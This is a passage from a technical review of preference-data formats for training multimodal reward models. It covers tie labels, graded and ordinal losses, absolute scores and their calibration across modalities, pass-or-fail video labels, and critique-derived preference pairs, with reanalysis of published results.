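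All of these ties came from automatic scores rather than from people. In translation, the automatic measure produced them. In summarisation, Chen and colleagues first trained a DPO model, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap under that model as the tie for each prompt. Two translations with nearly equal automatic scores may still differ in a way that readers notice at once.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

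A tie label adds a third possible answer to a binary comparison, and graded comparisons add several, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three earlier ways to train a reward model on graded comparisons, all of which adjust the binary loss. In the formulas below, d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one.

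The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin, m, from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

They tried setting the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The stronger the preference, the more the preferred response's score has to exceed the other's before the loss becomes small. The formula has the same form as Rao and Kupper's probability of a win, with m in place of α.

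For HelpSteer2, a text dataset with graded comparisons, the developers multiplied the loss by a weight, w, of 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −w × log sigmoid(d)

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset.

Apple's developers turned each grade into a probability, p, which researchers call a soft label:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example soft labels for four grades of preference. With a label of 0.65, one annotator's weak preference for A counts as if 65 out of 100 people had chosen A.

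The table shows how each method treats a pair with a gap of 1. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which shows how strongly and in which direction training changes the gap.

| Method | Grade | Setting | Loss | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Any | None | 0.31 | Widens it, 0.27 |
| Margin | Strongest | m = 3 | 2.13 | Widens it, 0.88 |
| Margin | Weakest | m = 0 | 0.31 | Widens it, 0.27 |
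| Weight | Strongest | w = 3 | 0.94 | Widens it, 0.81 |
| Weight | Weakest | w = 1 | 0.31 | Widens it, 0.27 |
| Soft label | Strongest | p = 0.95 | 0.36 | Widens it, 0.22 |
| Soft label | Weakest | p = 0.65 | 0.66 | Narrows it, 0.08 |

Margins and weights make strong preferences count for more, but they don't limit the gap for weak ones. A pair with the weakest grade still gets the full binary correction. Soft labels do limit the gap. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.6 when p is 0.65, so a gap of 1 is too wide, and at about 2.9 when p is 0.95.

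Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods rest on numbers chosen by hand and that none includes a model of how people assign grades. Nobody knows whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one, and developers have to choose again whenever the grades change. This criticism seems a little harsh on soft labels, since a developer could estimate p by showing a sample of pairs to many people and counting how many agree. But the developer would have to do this separately for each grade and probably for each modality.

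### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Rao and Kupper's model divides the possible gaps at two points, −α and α. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, it is an ordered logit with symmetric cut-points, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. Adding more cut-points allows for grades. Afsharrad and colleagues do this for reward models and learn the cut-points, which they call thresholds, from the data along with the scores.

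Suppose there are five possible labels and the thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to "equal", a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 to "A is slightly better" and anything above 1.5 to "A is much better". The two grades for B are the mirror image. People don't judge perfectly, so the model gives each label a probability:

P(label) = sigmoid(upper threshold − d) − sigmoid(lower threshold − d)

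At a gap of 1, "A is much better" has a probability of 0.378, "A is slightly better" has a probability of sigmoid(0.5) − sigmoid(−0.5), or 0.245, "equal" has 0.195, and the two labels in favour of B share the remaining 0.18. "Much better" is likelier than "slightly better", even though the gap falls in the interval for "slightly better", because that interval is narrow and the model allows for a lot of noise in people's judgements.

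The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. For "slightly better", the loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41. Training would not change the gap of 1, because 1 is exactly in the middle of that label's interval, but training would narrow a gap of 3 and widen a gap of 0. If the label were "much better", the loss would be 0.97 and training would widen the gap.

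The all-threshold loss is a different way to train the same thresholds, without a probability for each label. It checks the gap against every threshold and adds up the penalties:

loss = sum over all thresholds of −log sigmoid(distance on the correct side)

The distance is negative if the gap is on the wrong side. For "A is slightly better", the gap should be above −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 1.5. A gap of 1 meets all four conditions, with penalties of 0.08, 0.20, 0.47 and 0.47, for a total of about 1.23. If the model instead put B ahead by two points, three of the four conditions would fail and the loss would be about 5.3. For errors this serious, the all-threshold loss grows up to three times as fast as the likelihood loss, because each failed condition adds its own penalty.

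Afsharrad and colleagues' printed formula for the all-threshold loss doesn't quite match their likelihood formula. It places each grade in favour of A one interval too low, so "equal" and "A is slightly better" fall in the same interval. If their code has the same error, it would put this loss at a disadvantage in the experiments.

Once the gaps are in the right intervals, training can lower either loss indefinitely by scaling up all the scores and thresholds. Doubling them in the example gives a gap of 2 and an interval from 1 to 3, which raises the probability of "slightly better" from 0.245 to 0.462 even though the pair hasn't changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by adding a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Their thresholds kept growing throughout training without the penalty and settled with it.

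They also tried symmetric thresholds, like those in the example. Symmetry assumes that swapping the two responses just reverses the label, and it halves the number of thresholds to learn. The same method would work for DPO, with DPO's own reward gap replacing the score difference, but they left that experiment for later.

### How much grades helped on text

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two text datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people compared pairs of answers on a seven-step scale. They started from three text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr. They compared their ordinal losses with the margin, weight and soft-label methods on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

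The table shows each method's published results, averaged over the six combinations of starting model and dataset. The last column shows in how many of the twelve comparisons, six on each benchmark, the method came first.

| Method | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
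| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Likelihood, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds did best, by one or two points. The other two ordinal losses also learn their thresholds but did slightly worse than hand-chosen margins and weights, so learning the thresholds is not enough by itself to beat them.

Each result comes from a single training run, but another experiment in the paper indicates how much runs vary. When Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately moved three-quarters of the training labels up or down by one grade, the RewardBench average was 80.8%. When they moved all of the labels, it was 84.6%. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so much of this nearly four-point difference is probably chance. An average over twelve comparisons is steadier than a single run, but a lead of one or two points is still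 only suggestive.

These tables don't include an ordinary binary loss, so they can't show how much grades help. Afsharrad and colleagues report that comparison only for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The binary model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the best ordinal model 282, a reduction of 35%. This is the paper's strongest evidence for collecting grades, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

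The ordinal model's errors were also smaller. When it was wrong, it put the worse answer ahead by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the binary model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model makes mistakes mainly on close calls. But their penalty on its thresholds also keeps its scores small, and the binary model had no such penalty. A binary model with a limit on its scores might make small errors too. The benefit would also partly disappear in GRPO, which divides each score by the standard deviation of its group, so scores ten times as large produce the same training signal.

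Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the grade. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, which was harder, those figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Random guessing among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time and within one grade at most 43% of the time, so the model learned something about preference strength.

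For comparison, they took reward models trained with margins, weights and soft labels, then fitted thresholds to them. None came within one grade on more than 48.7% of the HelpSteer2 test set. But they fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the models. Reward models usually produce wider score gaps on the pairs they were trained on than on new ones, so the thresholds were probably too far apart for the test set. Fitting them on separate pairs would have been fairer to the older methods.

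All these results come from text. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes no images, audio or video, and the work on emotional speech described earlier used score differences only to choose which pairs to keep. It's unclear how well learning thresholds would work in other modalities. Using a single set of thresholds for an omni-modal reward model would mean assuming that a "slightly better" song beats its alternative by as much as a "slightly better" summary does. Separate thresholds for each modality would avoid that assumption and add only a few parameters to a model with billions. But people agree less about sound than about text even when they only have to pick a winner, so grades for sound may be too noisy to place the thresholds accurately.

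### A tie option in a benchmark for many modalities

Jin and colleagues provide evidence on ties beyond text. They run their benchmark of reward models in two versions. One leaves out the pairs that annotators labelled as ties, so a model chooses between A and B. The other includes those pairs and allows a tie as a third answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had the highest average in both versions, at 76.66% without ties and 66.54% with them. It was tested on seven of the nine tasks, excluding the two audio tasks.

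The drop of ten points is evidence that models find ties hard, and the published scores allow a more exact explanation. A score such as 88.25% on text must correspond to a whole number of correct answers, and working backwards from many models' scores shows that about 14% of the pairs in Claude's seven tasks are ties. If Claude had never answered "tie" and had made the same choices as before on the other pairs, it would have been wrong on every tied pair and averaged 66.5%, almost exactly its real score. The option to answer "tie" therefore gave it no net benefit. Either it hardly ever said "tie", or its correct ties were cancelled out by pairs with a clear winner that it called equal.

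Claude could answer "tie" in words, but reward models that output scores need a tie threshold, because two scores are almost never identical. If the gap between the scores is smaller than the threshold, the prediction is a tie. For example, if A scores 1 point higher than B, the prediction is a win for A with a threshold of 0.5 and a tie with a threshold of 1.5. Jin and colleagues try different thresholds on the benchmark and report the best accuracy.

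This favours the scoring models, since it uses the test answers to choose the threshold. A developer detecting ties in new data would have to choose the threshold on other labelled pairs, and would probably get lower accuracy. The threshold also doesn't transfer between reward models, because one model's scores may be spread ten times as widely as another's. Rao and Kupper's α and the thresholds of Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this problem because the model learns them in training, on the same scale as its scores.

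Even with this advantage, the scoring model that Jin and colleagues trained gained almost nothing from predicting ties. Its average accuracy was 73.68% without ties and 65.36% with them, and never predicting a tie would have given it about 65.2%. In five of the nine tasks, its published accuracy is the same as if it had never predicted a tie. So a small gap between two of its scores is a poor sign that people found the responses equal. This is expected of a model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, in which no pair pulls the gap towards zero. Training the same model with Rao and Kupper's formula would test whether its small gaps begin to match people's ties.

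The same calculation shows that the share of ties varies too much for one fixed tie rate to fit this benchmark well. About 19% of the pairs for questions about images are ties, but fewer than 4% of the pairs for generated audio. The lower rate for audio is surprising because listeners in other studies agreed so little about generated sound. One possible explanation is that annotators judged these pairs by specific written criteria. Another is that Jin and colleagues removed the pairs on which annotators couldn't agree, which may have included many close calls.

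### The case for binary labels

Binary labels are quick to collect and easy to explain, and they work with every standard training method. Broukhim and colleagues trust comparisons more than ratings of single clips. Graded comparisons keep at least part of that advantage because they are comparisons too, but asking how much better one clip is probably brings back some of the difficulty of rating. Only a direct test of binary against graded comparisons could show how much.

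A more serious worry is that annotators use grades differently. One may choose "much better" whenever a recording has no hiss, while another saves it for clips where the alternative is unusable. The two can agree on every winner and still disagree on most grades. A reward model that uses the same thresholds for every annotator treats their grades as equivalent.

Afsharrad and colleagues address this by moving labels by one grade. When they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced it to 75.7%. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb annotators' calibration errors. But they moved each label up or down at random, whereas a generous annotator would always move it in the same direction. Also, moving a label by one grade can turn a weak preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference.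 The average may have held steady because RewardBench depends mostly on which response won, which a binary label already records.

Learning separate thresholds for each annotator could be a remedy. This requires many labels from each person, which is realistic for a small paid team but not for users who each give a few trophies.

Developers can turn grades into binary labels later, but not the reverse. Grading takes annotators extra time, however. For two short text answers, deciding how much better one is could take nearly as long as reading them. For two videos, annotators spend most of their time watching, so the extra question adds little. But annotators also agree least about which response is better when the responses are video or audio, so those grades may not be dependable.

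## Can scores be compared across prompts and modalities?

Even a graded comparison doesn't record whether either response is good. A clip can be "much better" than its rival and still be unusable. An absolute score, which rates one response by itself, appears to solve this and to suit an omni-modal model, since a picture and a sound clip can each be scored without being compared. But a 3 out of 5 for the picture may mean something quite different from a 3 for the sound clip, whether the scores come from people or from a reward model.

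### Scores from people

Speech researchers have used absolute scores for decades. Several listeners rate a recording, usually from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. Some listeners are more lenient than others. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates each listener's bias by comparing their ratings with other listeners' ratings of the same recordings, then subtracts it.

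That correction doesn't help when all the listeners' ratings shift together, as they do when the other recordings in the test change. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took 187 speech systems that listeners had rated in one large test and ran new tests on the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the top 11. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from those 11 systems. Listeners who heard only the top 11 gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. High ratings were still more common than low ones, though, so the listeners kept some sense of absolute quality.

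The same effect may explain why published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech generator, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn against comparing these scores directly because the tests used different listeners and sentences. If scores for the same speech generator aren't comparable across tests, there is little reason to trust a comparison between a speech score and an image score.

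For images and video, raters often score several qualities separately, as they did for align-anything-200k. They can disagree about the middle of the scale, where one person gives a 3 and another gives the same output a 4. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites the work behind VideoScore, a model that scores generated videos. That work reported a kappa below 0.1 among its human raters in one trial. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

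### From scores to pairs

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using scores only to decide which of two responses is better. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with six collections of speech ratings. It paired recordings only within a collection, because the collections had different scoring standards. Where possible, the two recordings had the same words, speaker or system. The one with the higher mean opinion score became the preferred response.

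The same audio model ranked 75.83% of test pairs correctly when trained to predict scores, and 80.04% when trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap was larger on a collection that neither version had trained on, where the pair-trained version reached 77.73% and the score-trained version 72.23%. The test measures only ranking accuracy, which favours the version trained on pairs, but a reward model mostly has to rank responses anyway.

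Even the best model got at least 40% of the pairs with the smallest score differences wrong. Cao and colleagues see this as a failure to hear fine differences, but some of the labels on those pairs are probably wrong too. Suppose eight people rate each recording and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of half a point. If one recording is truly better by a quarter of a point, its average will be higher only about 69% of the time, compared with 98% if it is better by a full point.

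Requiring a larger score difference between paired outputs gives cleaner labels but discards data. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) used EvalMuse, a dataset in which at least three people rate each generated image from 1 to 5. It paired only the images with the highest and lowest average ratings for each prompt, so 32,700 scored images yielded only 3,000 pairs. The remaining pairs are also the easy ones, which may be why too large a minimum difference made models of emotional speech worse.

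Cao and colleagues kept the close pairs and trained a judge model by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward that depended on the score difference. On the closest pairs, a correct choice added up to 1 point to the reward and a mistake subtracted almost nothing. On pairs with a wide difference, a correct choice added nothing and a mistake subtracted 1 point. In the examples they give, accuracy rose by about two or three percentage points on pairs whose scores were within half a point of each other, and by about one percentage point or less overall.

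### A separate constant for every prompt

A reward model trained on pairs produces its own scores, which have a different problem. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt.

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so r and r′ predict the same choices and have the same loss on every comparison within a prompt. More comparisons of this kind can't show which set of scores is right. A developer could add 10 to every score for the prompt "a picture of a fox" and subtract 5 from every score for the prompt "a recording of rain" without changing how well the scores fit the data.

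In practice, these constants aren't random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference data with Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models and each model has taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model can score it only from features it shares with other responses. Two similar requests for a picture of a fox will therefore probably get similar constants. A picture and a sound clip have much less in common, so their constants may depend mostly on how the network represented each modality before preference training.

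The problem can also arise within a single prompt. An omni-modal model might answer "what does a thunderstorm look and sound like?" with either a picture or a recording. If annotators compared only pictures with pictures and recordings with recordings, adding a constant to every picture's score would not change the loss. The scores would then not be a reliable basis for choosing between a picture and a recording.

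If the data included comparisons across prompts or modalities, we could no longer shift the scores for one prompt or modality without changing the model's predictions. For example, adding 10 to the score of every picture would change the predicted result of comparing a picture with a recording. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting text comparisons to responses to the same prompt. But to compare across modalities, an annotator would have to decide whether a good picture of a fox is better than a mediocre recording of rain, and it isn't obvious what that choice would mean.

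### How noise changes the gap

Fixing the constants would still leave the units. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator perceives the quality of each response with some error and picks the one that seems better. If u is the true quality and s is the size of the errors, the probability of choosing A is

sigmoid((u_A − u_B) / s)

The reward model learns quality divided by annotator noise. If annotators are twice as noisy for audio as for text, the same improvement in quality produces half the gap in score.

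The agreement rates that Ji and colleagues measured without critiques give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose again that two annotators independently pick the truly better response with the same probability, q. Agreement, a, is then q² + (1 − q)², which gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the gap equals q, so the fitted gap is log(q / (1 − q)).

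| | Text to text | Text to audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, a | 73.2% | 58.7% |
| Chance that an annotator is right, q | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Fitted reward gap | 1.66 | 0.89 |

The better text answer would have nearly twice the lead in score of the better sound clip, even if both were equally large improvements over their rivals. Given the published margins for agreement, the lead would be between 1.55 and 1.78 for text and between 0.49 and 1.20 for sound.

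This is an illustration rather than an estimate for a real reward model. It assumes that the percentages measure agreement between two annotators, which Ji and colleagues don't make clear, and that every pair is equally difficult. If half the pairs were obvious and annotators chose at random on the rest, they would agree 75% of the time and the formula would give a gap of 1.76. But training would keep widening the gap on the obvious pairs and hold it near zero on the others. The sound clips may also have been closer in quality than the text answers, in which case a smaller gap would be correct.

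### When the difference matters

The constants do not affect the choice when developers only compare responses to one prompt, as in best-of-N selection or building a preference pair for DPO, provided annotators have compared all the modalities those responses use. They also cancel in reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, because the ideal policy's probabilities must still sum to one for each prompt.

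The units of the scores matter more, because they affect how far training shifts the model. The optimal policy multiplies the original model's odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. With β at 1, a text gap of 1.66 multiplies the odds by 5.3 and an audio gap of 0.89 multiplies them by 2.4. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 28 and 5.9. Using the same β for every modality could therefore change the model's text much more than its audio.

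Both problems matter when developers pool scores from different prompts, for example to keep every response that scores above 3 or to train on the top tenth of a mixed collection. If picture prompts have a constant of 2 and sound prompts a constant of 0, a cutoff of 3 will let in mediocre pictures and reject good recordings. The average reward could also rise simply because the latest batch had more picture prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for uses such as safety checks, where a single score has to be meaningful by itself.

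GRPO avoids much of this by normalizing scores within each prompt. Suppose four text answers score 1.66, 1.66, 0 and 0, and four sound clips score 10.89, 10.89, 10 and 10. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant of 10, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in units. Both groups become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

GRPO normalizes scores within a group, so four clips with scores of 10.01, 10.01, 10 and 10 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the clips are equally good and the differences are just reward model errors, GRPO trains on those errors as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. This is likely to be more common in modalities with noisy labels. If developers add a picture score to a sound score for the same response before normalizing, the score with the wider spread will dominate the total, and normalizing afterward won't correct the imbalance.

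### Pass-or-fail labels for video

Lian and colleagues object to comparisons within a prompt for a different reason. They argue that two videos made from the same prompt are often so close in quality that annotators guess, which makes the labels noisy. Their annotators watched one video at a time and marked it pass or fail on three criteria: whether its motion obeyed physical laws, whether people and objects kept their proper form, and whether it matched the prompt. The training set contains 250,000 videos.

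Five annotators tried both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons on a sample. Kappa was 0.49 for the labels and 0.35 for the comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% and 55%, which overstates the difference. Chance agreement, calculated from kappa and raw agreement, was about 55% for the labels but only about 30% for the comparisons, so the comparison task must have had more than two possible answers.

Pass-or-fail labels are also more consistent partly because they require less detailed judgments. If two videos both pass, the labels don't record which is better. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Broukhim and colleagues, who trust comparisons more than separate ratings. Applying a clear rule with two outcomes may be easier than rating on a five-point scale or choosing between two nearly equal videos.

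To train a reward model, Lian and colleagues treat every passing video as better than every failing one, even when their prompts differ. A hundred passes and a hundred fails can make 10,000 pairs. Because these pairs link different prompts, the scores have only one undetermined additive constant for the set instead of one per prompt. But this works only if passing is equally hard for every prompt, and a video of a vase on a table is much easier to get right than one of a gymnast.

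Pairs across prompts worked about as well as pairs within a prompt. On videos from outside generators, accuracy with the two kinds of pairs was 79.54% and 79.22%, respectively, for physics and form, and 60.25% and 59.26% for matching the prompt. The main benefit of pairing across prompts was that developers could use prompts with only one video. But both kinds of pairs came from pass-or-fail labels, so this experiment doesn't show whether direct comparisons would have trained a worse model. The argument against direct comparisons is based on the agreement test.

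Lian and colleagues also paired passing videos with each other and labelled them as ties, which pulls their scores together. Without ties, the reward model can score one passing video far above another because of an irrelevant feature. If one video in a GRPO group of eight scores higher than the other seven, and those seven score equally, its normalized advantage is +2.65, so the policy learns mostly from that video.

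Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.63% to 78.27%. But a video generator trained with that reward model scored 0.900 on an automatic measure of how realistic people look, compared with 0.869 without the ties and 0.843 before training. Adding ties between failing videos as well lowered the score to 0.870. Some failures are much worse than others, so labeling two failing videos as equal can give the reward model false training data.

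Another experiment came close to giving the scores a fixed meaning by adding a penalty that trained each score to predict whether the video would pass, so that zero would mean an even chance. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the generator did worse, at 0.883. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the average gap between passes and fails, which shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO would cancel the effect if every gap shrank by the same proportion. The penalty may instead have blurred differences between similar videos, as they also suggest.

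### Pairs and scores in one reward model

Wang and colleagues trained a single reward model, UnifiedReward, on both preference pairs and single scores. Its roughly 236,000 training examples cover understanding and generation tasks for images and video.

| Task | Pairs | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Image generation | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Video understanding | 17,000 | 34,000 |
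| Video generation | 10,000 | 56,600 |

UnifiedReward started as LLaVA-OneVision, a model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about images and video. It learned to judge responses in text, either by naming the better one or by giving a score. The UnifiedReward paper calls its training data human preference data, although an automatic scoring system chose the video-generation pairs. The researchers changed the instructions to suit each dataset instead of converting the scores to a common range, so the meaning of a 3 depends on the instructions in the request. None of the training pairs compares an image with a video.

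The researchers used both abilities to make preference pairs for other models:

1. The model they want to improve produces ten responses to a prompt.
2. UnifiedReward splits these into five pairs and picks a winner from each.
3. It scores all ten responses.
4. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring loser becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

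All ten responses share a prompt, so this procedure does not require comparing scores across prompts. It does require scores that separate the responses, and UnifiedReward's are so coarse that Lian and colleagues found many videos with exactly the same score. With those ties counted as errors, UnifiedReward's accuracy at judging how well their own videos matched the prompt was only 16.45%. Choosing winners first makes the procedure less dependent on the scores.

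Choosing training pairs by both ranking and score worked best for SDXL, an image generator. Its rating from ImageReward, another reward model, rose from 0.84 before training to 0.94 with pairs chosen by score alone, 1.01 by ranking alone and 1.09 by both. Choosing pairs at random lowered it to 0.75. The results for video understanding were mixed. LLaVA-Video's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 65.0% on MSRVTT, a set of open-ended questions, but only from 63.3% to 63.5% on the multiple-choice questions in Video-MME.

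Wang and colleagues also tested whether learning to judge one task helps with another. The table shows the reward model's accuracy in percent, excluding ties for the generation tasks. "Other task" means adding generation data to understanding data in the same modality, or the reverse. "Other modality" means adding video data to image data for the same task, or the reverse.

| Task judged | One task only | With other task | With other modality | All four |
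|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 47.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| Image generation | 64.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Video understanding | 74.2 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Video generation | 62.4 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 79.3 |

Joint training helped in every row. The joint model also trained for longer, but giving the single-task models the same number of training steps added less than two points to each, far too little to explain the difference. However, those extra steps repeated old examples, while the joint model saw new ones. The gain could therefore come at least partly from more varied data, whatever the task, rather than from training on the tasks together.

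Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to judge. Before this training, LLaVA-OneVision chose the better of two answers about an image only 29.6% of the time, when guessing should give about 50%. Training on video generation alone raised this to 36.0%, and video understanding alone raised it to 40.2%. Examples of judging in any modality could teach a model to follow the instructions and commit to an answer, without teaching it much about images.

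The benefit also depended on how much data each task had. With 10,000 examples for each of the four tasks, accuracy on video generation was 71.5%. Increasing only the other three tasks to 30,000 examples each reduced it to 69.8%. With 30,000 for video generation as well, it rose to 72.9%. These differences are small, but accuracy fell at each step as the other tasks' data grew and rose at each step as video-generation data was added. UnifiedReward has no audio data, so these experiments can't show whether joint training would improve accuracy on audio or reduce it in the same way.

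## Can written critiques, criteria or rubrics serve as one format for all modalities?

Scores for pictures and recordings may have no common unit, but the sentence "the door slams too early" means the same thing about a sound clip, a video or a short story. Ji and colleagues argue for written feedback on this basis. The earlier ImageBind project used images to connect other kinds of data, and they propose using language to connect preferences, since people can already explain in words what is wrong with a picture, a song or an essay. Complaints about a hiss and a blurred face then fit the same format, and any model that reads text could learn from both.

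Written feedback is attractive as a common format, but it has limits. Someone can know which of two violin clips sounds better without being able to explain why. An annotator or model that can't detect a wrong chord won't write a useful critique of it. The usual training methods also still need pairs or scores, so written feedback has to be converted into them or used to help produce them.

Three systems use written critiques, criteria or rubrics at different points. Ji and colleagues turn critiques into new preference pairs. Jin and colleagues place a written criterion before each comparison. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that must justify its choice under five fixed headings.

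### How a critique becomes a preference pair

Ji and colleagues call their method learning from language feedback. Suppose a model describes a photograph of two apples on a table and mentions a knife that isn't there. The method then has five steps:

1. Developers make a critic by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the prompts, responses and critiques in align-anything-200k. The critic learns to write a critique when it receives a prompt and a response.
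2. The original model answers a new prompt: "two apples and a knife on a table".
3. The critic writes a critique with a suggested change: the picture contains no knife, so leave it out.
4. The original model answers again, with the suggestion added to the prompt: "two apples on a table".
5. The second answer becomes the preferred response, and the first becomes the rejected one.

The pairs are then used for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on). The idea comes from Constitutional AI, in which a text model criticises and revises its own answers.

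The policy therefore trains on binary pairs, as in ordinary DPO, and not on the critique itself, which only changes what each pair contains. The two answers about the apples differ mainly in what they say about the knife, so their label is much easier to interpret than one for answers from different models, which may differ in length, tone and facts at once.

This is a useful way to get the detail of a critique into a loss that accepts only winners and losers. It works less well if the second answer also changes in ways the critique didn't ask for. That can easily happen because, in the published formula, the model generates the new answer from the prompt and the feedback, without the first answer as input, so an image generator would draw a whole new picture.

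The method also assumes that the revised response is better than the original. Ji and colleagues tested this on new prompts, with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The revised response won between 57% and 67% of the comparisons, depending on the task. When the untrained model acted as its own critic, the revised response won only 33% to 48%, so the critic needs training. Even with a trained critic, at least a third of the revisions failed to win, so a developer who used every pair without checking would be training on many wrong labels.

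### How much the critiques added

To keep the comparison fair, Ji and colleagues used the same number of critique-derived pairs as ordinary pairs. They trained five models and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows each model's score before training and how much each method changed it.

| Task and test | Model | Before | DPO | DPO with critiques | PPO | PPO with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
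| Questions about images, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| Questions about images, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| Image generation, ImageReward | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
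| Image generation, HPS v2 | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| Mixed text and images, InterleavedBench | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Questions about video, Video-ChatGPT | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Questions about audio, AIR-Bench | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

The critique pairs beat the ordinary pairs in all eighteen comparisons. Several comparisons use the same model, so they aren't independent, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance. On the four image rows, which use a scale of roughly 0 to 100, critiques added about four points on average to both DPO and PPO.

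Ji and colleagues summarise the table as an average improvement of 5.83 times over ordinary training, which makes the effect look much larger than it is. On video questions, scored on a five-point scale, ordinary DPO raised the score by 0.02 and the critique pairs raised it by 0.28, fourteen times as much. The ratio is this large because 0.02 is almost no gain. If ordinary DPO had gained 0.04, the ratio would have been seven.

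Ordinary DPO improved the score in eight of the nine rows, and the ratio in those rows averages about 5. Without the two largest ratios (14 on video questions and about 13 for the larger LLaVA model on MIA-Bench), the average falls to about 2.1. Where ordinary PPO improved the score, the ratios range from 1.2 to 4.

The table also shows much weaker results for audio and video than for images. With PPO, critiques changed the models' scores by at most 0.04 points on both. DPO did better, at least on video. A developer could reasonably expect critiques to help with questions about images, but the evidence for video comes from one model and one training method, and the gain for audio is tiny.

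### Were the words responsible?

Critique pairs also differ from ordinary pairs in who wrote the answers. Ordinary pairs contain responses from the 27 models that supplied the dataset, so the policy mostly learns from other models' answers. The policy wrote both answers in a critique pair, so these pairs expose it to its own typical mistakes, which could help even without a written critique.

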